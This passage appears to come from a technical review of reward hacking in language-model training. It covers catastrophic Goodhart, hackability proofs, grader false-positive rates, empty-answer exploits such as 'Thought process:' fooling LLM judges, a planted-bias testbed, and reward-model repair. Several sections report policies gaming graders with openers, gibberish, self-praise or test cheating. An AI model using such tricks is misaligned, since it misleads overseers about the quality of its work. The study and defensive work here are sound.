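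Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting sampled answers, but did not train a policy or use human labels. Their study and Gao and colleagues' both treat the gold model's judgement as correct, so neither measures the harm from human mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude from later work on reward models that write out their judgements that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make these models more robust to overoptimisation.

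### When a small change to the policy can hide a large error

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping that a policy close to the original can't exploit many errors. Whether this works depends partly on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if

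$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Under the original policy, one answer in a million has an error above 100. If 1% of a new policy's answers have errors that large, the average score rises by about 1.5 and the KL divergence is only 0.08. If instead 0.01% of its answers have errors above 10,000, the average score rises by the same amount but the divergence falls to 0.002. As the errors get larger, the policy can get the same rise from fewer answers, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

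Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, any gain in usefulness over the original policy shrinks to zero as the divergence approaches zero. They call this combination of a high score and no gain in usefulness *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and the researchers think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to produce other policies.

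If the errors are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how far the average error can rise, and that rise approaches zero as the limit does. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then reducing the KL penalty towards zero makes the true value grow without limit. The same happens if a developer selects only answers that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold.

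This second result is about the limit, so it doesn't rule out a long decline before then. The loophole example meets the result's conditions for the threshold method, since the loophole adds a fixed amount to a normal error and is independent of the true value. But the expected true value in the table falls from 2.9 to −1 and recovers only at a score of about 16, which a real policy might never reach.

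The researchers tested two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For the larger one, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normal, although a test on random token strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored very highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find a string that exploits the reward model more effectively.

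Kwa and colleagues suspect that, if reward models have light-tailed errors, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall because the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the reward model makes no mistakes on very good or very bad answers, but makes large random errors on answers with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero for every kind of answer, but extremely high scores come almost entirely from answers in that range, so however strongly a developer selects for the score, the expected true value can't rise much above 1.

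A grader whose score runs from 0 to 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, but optimising against it can still go wrong. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, the checker gave only credit or no credit, and accuracy collapsed when it credited every answer containing "python".

### Why almost every learned reward can be hacked

A developer might hope to find a learned reward that is incomplete but safe, so that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

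$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A higher learned score then never means fewer points for the owner, though the owner's total may stay the same.

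This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 from the learned reward and 1.9 from the true one. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 from both. Switching to the second policy raises the learned reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is nearly always hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the policies include all random ones, the only exceptions are pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. In all other cases, a small change in those frequencies can increase one sum while decreasing the other. The result holds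 even when the policies are limited to those that score nearly as high as possible, or those that act almost without randomness.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The definition counts a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order, even if training would never produce either policy. The researchers therefore call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

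"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable alternative that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A single training run produces a finite series of policies, so some safe learned reward exists for that series. But the reward a developer has actually trained may not be a safe one, and training with a different reward would have produced a different series.

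*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the learned reward's best policy with a trusted reference policy. The learned reward must be correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and it is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but still exceeds the reference policy's would not count as reward hacking.

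### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward that makes very few mistakes on its training data can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a reward model has an average error of 0.01 on its training data. It could score every answer exactly except for one worthless kind, which makes up 1% of the data and gets a perfect score. A policy that learns to give only that kind of answer earns a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy. If a perfect answer was possible, the regret here is 1, the maximum.

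The average error on a held-out test from the same source would also be about 0.01. It is small because the bad answers are rare in the data, and training the agent makes them more common.

If the policy gives no answer more than $k$ times as often as the data does, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most $k$ times its average error on the data. Best-of-n sampling raises the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $n$. If the data came from the same policy and the average error on it is 0.01, picking the best of 10 answers keeps the average error below 0.1. Picking the best of 100 could raise it to about 0.63 if the error comes from the 1% of answers that are worthless but get the top score, because 63% of batches of 100 would contain at least one of them. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how much more common it can make an answer.

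To rule out high regret for a policy that can do anything, the reward model's average error on the data must be tiny compared with the share of the rarest behavior. If some kind of answer makes up one in a million of the data, the average error must be below one in ten million to rule out a regret above 0.1 from that kind of answer alone. This is the worst case, and a real reward model may not have its errors concentrated in one easily learned kind of answer. But training searches for whatever scores highest, so the usual case may be closer to the worst case than it would be for a random change to the policy.

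### Whether more capable agents exploit more

A more capable agent could find loopholes that a weaker one misses, but it could also earn its score by doing the task as intended more often. In the first systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulations: traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of the nine flawed, hand-written rewards they used, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

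In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, the agent's behavior changed suddenly. In a traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true objective was short journeys. Small models learned to merge with little disruption. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the motorway drive faster but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Longer training and finer control also made hacking worse in some of the simulations. But in one version of the Atari game, larger agents did better on both rewards.

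Except in the traffic example, the flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even for the agents that hacked them. A developer who checked the correlation before training would therefore have missed most of the problems.

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size when they compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its learned and gold rewards was also about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they warned that their curves might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

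Recent evidence on coding agents mostly suggests that stronger models reward hack less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more programming problems cheated less often. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much better coding agents did on tests they could see than on hidden ones. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests. The stronger ones had a smaller gap because they did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest had some gap.

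These comparisons do not separate the effects of model size, training and task difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games with planted loopholes and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. A strong model may therefore look honest on a test mainly because it finds the test easy. Further reinforcement learning may increase cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 cheated on 0.6% of the benchmark's tasks and R1-Zero on 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that does not draw any general conclusion about size from such figures.

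*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) also finds that the published evidence is mixed and usually covers only two to five model sizes. The coding and game results come from tests and planted loopholes, not learned rewards, so they provide little evidence of how a larger policy would behave when trained against a fixed reward model. The growth rule from the drawer experiments suggests that this behaviour depends on what the extra ability is good for. An exploit has less of an advantage if the extra ability makes honest answers earn more reward, but a decline can start without any sign of it in smaller models if the extra ability makes a new exploit possible.

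## How false-positive rates are measured

To compare the credit that right and wrong answers earn, developers need a way to tell them apart. The arithmetic experiments had an exact checker, but a developer with an exact checker would usually train on it directly. Most developers have to estimate the false-positive rate (FPR) from a sample of attempts, judging them with a method they trust more than the learned reward but can't practically use on every attempt.

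### From a sample to a rate

The developer samples attempts from the policy, gets a trusted verdict on each, and counts how many of the failures the learned reward scored as successes. The trusted verdict may come from an exact check, experts, or stronger models that take no part in training. For an agent that operates a computer, it could come from the state the agent leaves behind, such as a booking record, rather than the agent's closing message.

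Suppose the learned reward credits none of 300 failures. If its true FPR is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%$$

If a learned reward credits none of 300 failures, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With no false positives among $n$ failures, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. If the reward credits 15 of the 300, the estimate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

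A false-positive rate of 1% can matter in training. Egashira and colleagues graded 128,000 answers in each of their arithmetic runs. If half of those answers were wrong, a 1% rate would mean rewarding 640 wrong answers.

The precision of a measured false-positive rate depends on the number of failures. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1,500 attempts to produce 300 failures, so the interval tends to widen as the policy improves unless the developer collects more attempts. The formula also assumes that the failures are independent. Failures on the same question often resemble one another, and the learned reward may give them all the same verdict. If 300 failures come from 30 questions, ten from each, and the verdicts within a question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 55 independent failures. If the learned reward accepts none of the 300, the upper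 limit on the false-positive rate is then about 5%.

### One count, several percentages

Papers divide the number of false positives by different totals. In the made-up example from the start, a learned reward credited 90 of 100 successes and 45 of 900 failures, which gives three different figures depending on the total used.

| Total | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts (the FPR) | 45/900 | 5% |
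| All attempts | 45/1,000 | 4.5% |
| Credited attempts | 45/135 | 33% |

Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives as a share of all judgements, although they call it a rate. To choose graders for their experiments, they compared several models with the majority vote of a reference panel, on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Each judgement covers one rubric criterion. The first three columns below show their medical results. These add up to 100% in each row, which a false-positive rate, a false-negative rate and an agreement rate would not normally do.

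| Grader | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits | Rough FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 49% |

The last column estimates the FPR by dividing the third column by 0.75. The panel gave this policy a score of about 0.25 on medical questions before training, which suggests that it failed roughly three quarters of the criteria. The score probably counts a criterion as met only if all three panel members agree, which would make the true rates somewhat higher. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of all judgements, which by the same method is an FPR of about 28%.

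### A rate that moves, and a verdict that can be wrong

Training can change the FPR while the learned reward stays the same, as in the rare-pattern example. Egashira and colleagues therefore measured the FPR throughout training, using the answers that the policy generated for training. They went through the questions only once, so the policy had not trained on a question before they measured its answers to it.

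Mistakes in the trusted verdict can also distort the rate. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and that the learned reward credits 95% of successes and 2% of failures. If the trusted verdict wrongly rejects 5% of the successes, 40 good attempts are counted with the 200 real failures, and the learned reward probably credits 38 of those 40. The developer then finds 42 credited attempts among 240 labeled failures and reports an FPR of 17.5% instead of 2%. If only 100 attempts had succeeded, the same 5% error rate would give a measured FPR of about 2.5%. The measured FPR can therefore rise as the policy improves, even if the real one is constant.

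The measured false-positive rate is too low when the trusted verdict and the learned reward make the same mistakes. For example, a panel that accepts the same empty phrases as the grader would count responses containing them as successes rather than false positives.

### Following undeserved credit through training

Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as graders on science questions as well as the medical ones described earlier, for four runs in all. There were 12,519 medical and 19,806 science training questions, each with its own rubric. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

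$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for an explanation and −4 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer with only the right dose scores $(5+4)/12=0.75$. A blank answer scores $4/12=0.33$, even if the grader makes no mistakes. The rubrics in the training data had only positive weights, although some of their criteria still gave points for avoiding a fault.

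Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and the researchers measured how much of the grader's new credit the panel rejected. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

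with the sums running over all criteria for all 300 questions. The science runs followed the same pattern as the medical ones.

| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but their share of undeserved new credit grew just as fast.

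The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so a rate of 65% is not a false-positive rate of 65%. Even a policy that had stopped changing would answer slightly differently at each checkpoint, and some criteria would gain credit by chance. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, which probably explains part of the rise in the exploitation rate. The policy also stopped improving on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

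The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. They used *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall for "met" and "not met" verdicts separately, then averages the two results. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same as the panel members, with 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that it rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs. The comparison used different rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it is only a rough guide to how the panel performed on the trained policies.

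### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that the panel unanimously judged unmet. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three groups. One rubric asks the response to state that blood plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader might misread this criterion in any of the three ways.

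| Mistake | Share of cases | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Compares plasma with red cells but omits the dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Discusses anaemia in pregnancy, and the grader infers the rest |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Mentions that pregnancy changes the blood |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. A small sample of mistakes from the start of a run may therefore show a developer which kinds to expect later. However, GPT models provided both a panel member and the diagnoses, so the categories may partly reflect how those models describe errors.

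### A warning sign without a judge

Asking three expensive models about every criterion costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each question, and computed how probable each answer was with and without the rubric in view. Write $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$ for the average log-probability per token. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average over all these answers of

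$$\Delta=\ell^{\text{without}}-\ell^{\text{with}}$$

If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. On medical questions, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best for all three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the grader's peak.

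The method works because the policy already wrote good answers when it could see the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave these answers 0.75 before any training, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved when the policy couldn't see the rubric. The gap would probably be less useful for a task that the policy can't do even with instructions. It also can't reveal a bad rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric.

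### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A low FPR shows that the grader applies the criteria correctly, but the criteria may not capture what the developer wants. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained policy with the final policy from the GPT-OSS-120B medical run. The panel models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

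| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of criteria rewarding included content that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and included more incorrect claims.

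The evidence is correlational, and the judges' instructions probably affected the result. The rubric-free judges rated conciseness separately and were told to pay special attention to factual errors, which favors short answers. On HealthBench questions, where about 22% of the weight went to correctness and the absence of faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Still, measuring the grader's errors against the rubric would not have detected the decline, because GPT-OSS-120B could have applied every criterion perfectly and rewarded the same answers.

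### Benchmarks with fixed answers

Developers often choose a learned reward before training by testing it on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known verdicts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as having 1,865 cases in six groups, including factuality, maths and safety. In five groups, each case has one good answer and three worse ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This measures accuracy rather than a false-positive rate, because a reward model has no cutoff score for giving credit.

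*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. It found that the scores better predicted the results of best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training. This doesn't mean that a developer should choose a less accurate model, because differences among the best models on an ageing benchmark may reflect little more than its quirks.

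*VerifyBench* (2025) and its harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, test graders that judge an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. A grader's accuracy on these benchmarks is very weak evidence of how it judges answers outside them.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found false positives by accident. While they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only openers like "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader gave them credit.

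The researchers turned the discovery into a test with ten "answers" that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each one to a range of graders, along with questions and reference answers from five datasets. Because every submission is wrong by construction, no trusted grader is needed to check the results, and the share that earns credit is the true false-positive rate for these answers.

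| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | Average FPR on empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 85.3% | 12.4% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 84.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 77.1% | 80.6% |

The graders' accuracies on VerifyBench differ by at most about three points, but their FPRs range from 1% to 81%. If 1% of a benchmark's answers were empty, a grader that marked two thirds of them correct would lose less than a point of accuracy. Multi-sub RM, the only one of these graders trained to grade answers, has by far the lowest FPR.

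The false-positive rate (FPR) did not fall steadily as graders got larger. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with a low FPR, and the FPR rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average FPR from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

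The most effective change was to leave the question out of the grader's prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero, possibly because the grader had been solving the problem itself and then approving its own solution. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A grader often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

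Zhao and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter grader after adding 20,000 first sentences of model answers to its training data, all labeled "wrong". Its average FPR on the ten empty answers fell to 0.1%, and its VerifyBench accuracy was 94.5%. They kept the ten test answers out of the new training data, so the grader couldn't simply have memorized them. However, these probes test only one family of tricks. A search for similar phrases turned up "mental process", which GPT-4o marked correct on 16.1% of the GSM8K problems.

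### When a better test score led to worse training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a grader that does better on a fixed set of answers also does better when used in training. They further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check maths answers, and used it to grade only those that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a test set of such answers, the extra training raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

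The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version of the grader. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. With the original grader, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. With the improved grader, the reward surged after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's score then fell steeply. The policy had started answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. On six maths benchmarks, the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the original grader and 55.0% for the rules alone.

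A more accurate grader is not necessarily easier to fool. Another grader, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than either version. It credited 78% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it credited were correct. It was also hard to fool in training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdict. This is probably because xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first, which gives a misleading answer more text to influence.

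Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. The original grader marked 23.6% of the answers made of empty symbols as correct, but the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect a stronger policy would have. A high FPR on trick answers is therefore a sign that a loophole exists, but a policy may not find it in a particular run.

Their results for Qwen2.5-72B are puzzling next to those of Zhao and colleagues. On average, the model accepted 1.2% of the trick answers in one study and 66.8% of the empty answers in the other. The studies used different questions, tricks and prompts, and Zhao and colleagues had found that prompts matter a great deal. Shan and Shao (2026) similarly point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a rubric's wording, layout and required output format can all change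 the score. An FPR describes a model with a particular prompt on a particular set of answers, and it may not carry over if any of these changes.

GPT-4o may also be unreliable as the reference. It agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues found that it credited up to 53.6% of empty answers, depending on the phrase and dataset. Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't establish that a reference will still work once the policy starts reward hacking. GPT-4o evidently still worked in this run, since the score it gave fell.

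### Planting the bias

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds one known bias to a grader. The training reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\, b$$

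$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from a language model. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if it finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular layout.

The system records the clean score and the bonus separately. The average gap between the biased and clean scores equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that trigger the bonus, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ a gap of 0.25 means that half of them do. The researchers also track how common the feature is among the highest-scoring answers. They say hacking starts at the first step where both measures pass their thresholds. Since any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and use the step that comes up most often.

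The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. In the other two, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

To explain the timing, they measured how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. They used an *odds ratio*, which is 1 if the feature is equally common in good and bad answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones.

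| Setting | Odds ratio at the start | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessings, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Layout, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that is at least as common in good answers as in bad ones spreads along with the good answers, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. The conditional advantage in the arithmetic runs measured a similar relation. Six data points from one small model can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a short run can look clean even if an exploit would appear with more training. Checks that ended at step 300 would have missed both cases of self-praise. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1 after training, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4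 after training without the bias.

Researchers can also use the testbed to evaluate methods for detecting reward hacking. They gave an AI agent the training logs, without the clean scores or any hint of the planted bias, and asked it when hacking began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed hacking in three of the six. Comparing early answers with late ones seems to matter, because a single blessing at the end of a medical answer looks harmless.

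CHERRL measures the effect of a known bias, which is different from finding a real grader's unknown biases. Its clean score also comes from a language model, and "clean" means only that the researchers added no bonus to it.

### What to report besides an average

Zhao and colleagues report each grader's worst false-positive rate as well as its average. General-Verifier, another model trained for grading, credited 9.7% of the empty answers on average, but on competition maths problems it credited "Thought process:" 87% of the time. A policy trained on those problems with this grader could earn reward most of the time by giving only that phrase.

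A developer who sorts her sampled failures by kind can see how the false-positive rate differs between kinds. Suppose a grader credits 12 of 310 failures, or 3.9%, with an interval of 2.2% to 6.6%. If 20 of the failures end by claiming to have checked the result, and the grader credited 9 of those, the rate is 45% for that kind and 1% for the rest. The interval for 9 of 20 is wide, about 26% to 66%, so she should generate and test more such answers. She should also report how often the grader credits correct answers.

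A report of false-positive rates should include the counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. It should also include the grader's exact prompt, the training step that produced the answers, and the error rate of the trusted verdict on a sample that experts have checked. If the reward uses a rubric, having judges compare answers without seeing the rubric would show whether better scores mean better answers.

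Many false-positive rates are easiest to measure before training, when failures are plentiful, but the most informative sample probably comes from the end of training, after the mix of failures has changed.

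## Training the reward model to make fewer false positives

Developers can also use the failures that a policy produces late in training to repair the learned reward. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, they can change the model itself, whereas the thresholded similarity reward changed only how the agent receives its score. These repairs differ mainly in where the information about the mistakes comes from.

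### Fresh labels on current behavior

The most direct fix is to alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model. After the policy trains for a while, the developer samples its latest answers, evaluators compare them, and the reward model trains on both the new and old comparisons. The policy then resumes training against the updated reward model. This procedure closed the loopholes in the Atari games.

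The loop takes a lot of computing and labor. Huang and colleagues call retraining the whole reward model at every step computationally prohibitive. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so fitting eight new ones from scratch would take at least 16,000 comparisons, or about 270 hours of work at a minute each. Reusing old comparisons reduces this labor, but the reward model still needs enough new ones to learn about the new behavior.

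Evaluators who can be fooled will repeat their mistakes in the fresh labels, so after several rounds of labeling and training, the remaining exploits will mostly be those that evaluators don't notice. Suppose a policy has learned two exploits, and evaluators prefer the obvious one to a good answer 10% of the time and the convincing one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the obvious exploit 2.2 points below a good answer and the convincing one 0.8 points above it. Further training then removes the obvious exploit and makes the convincing one more common.

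### The agent's own attempts as examples of failure

Success classifiers allow a version of this loop without human labels. In 2018, Fu and colleagues proposed VICE (variational inverse control with events). The developer supplies only examples of success, and the classifier is trained to treat whatever the agent does as failure. If a robot learns to get a falsely high score by holding a cup in front of the shelf, that pose soon becomes common among the failure examples and its score drops.

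The problem comes when the agent starts to succeed, because its successes then count as failures too. With equal numbers of examples on each side, the best possible classifier gives an attempt the score

$$D=\frac{p_{\text{success}}}{p_{\text{success}}+p_{\text{agent}}}$$

where the two terms are how common such an attempt is among the success examples and among the agent's own attempts. If the classifier could see only whether the task was done, a success would score $1/(1+q)$ when the agent succeeds in a share $q$ of its attempts. This falls from nearly 1 for a beginner to 0.5 for a perfect agent, while failures score 0. Success would therefore always pay more than failure.

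Real classifiers also receive irrelevant details as input, such as the exact route an expert took. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) argue in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that as the agent improves, these details become the only way to tell its attempts from the expert's. The classifier learns them, and can then score a successful attempt as low as a failed one.

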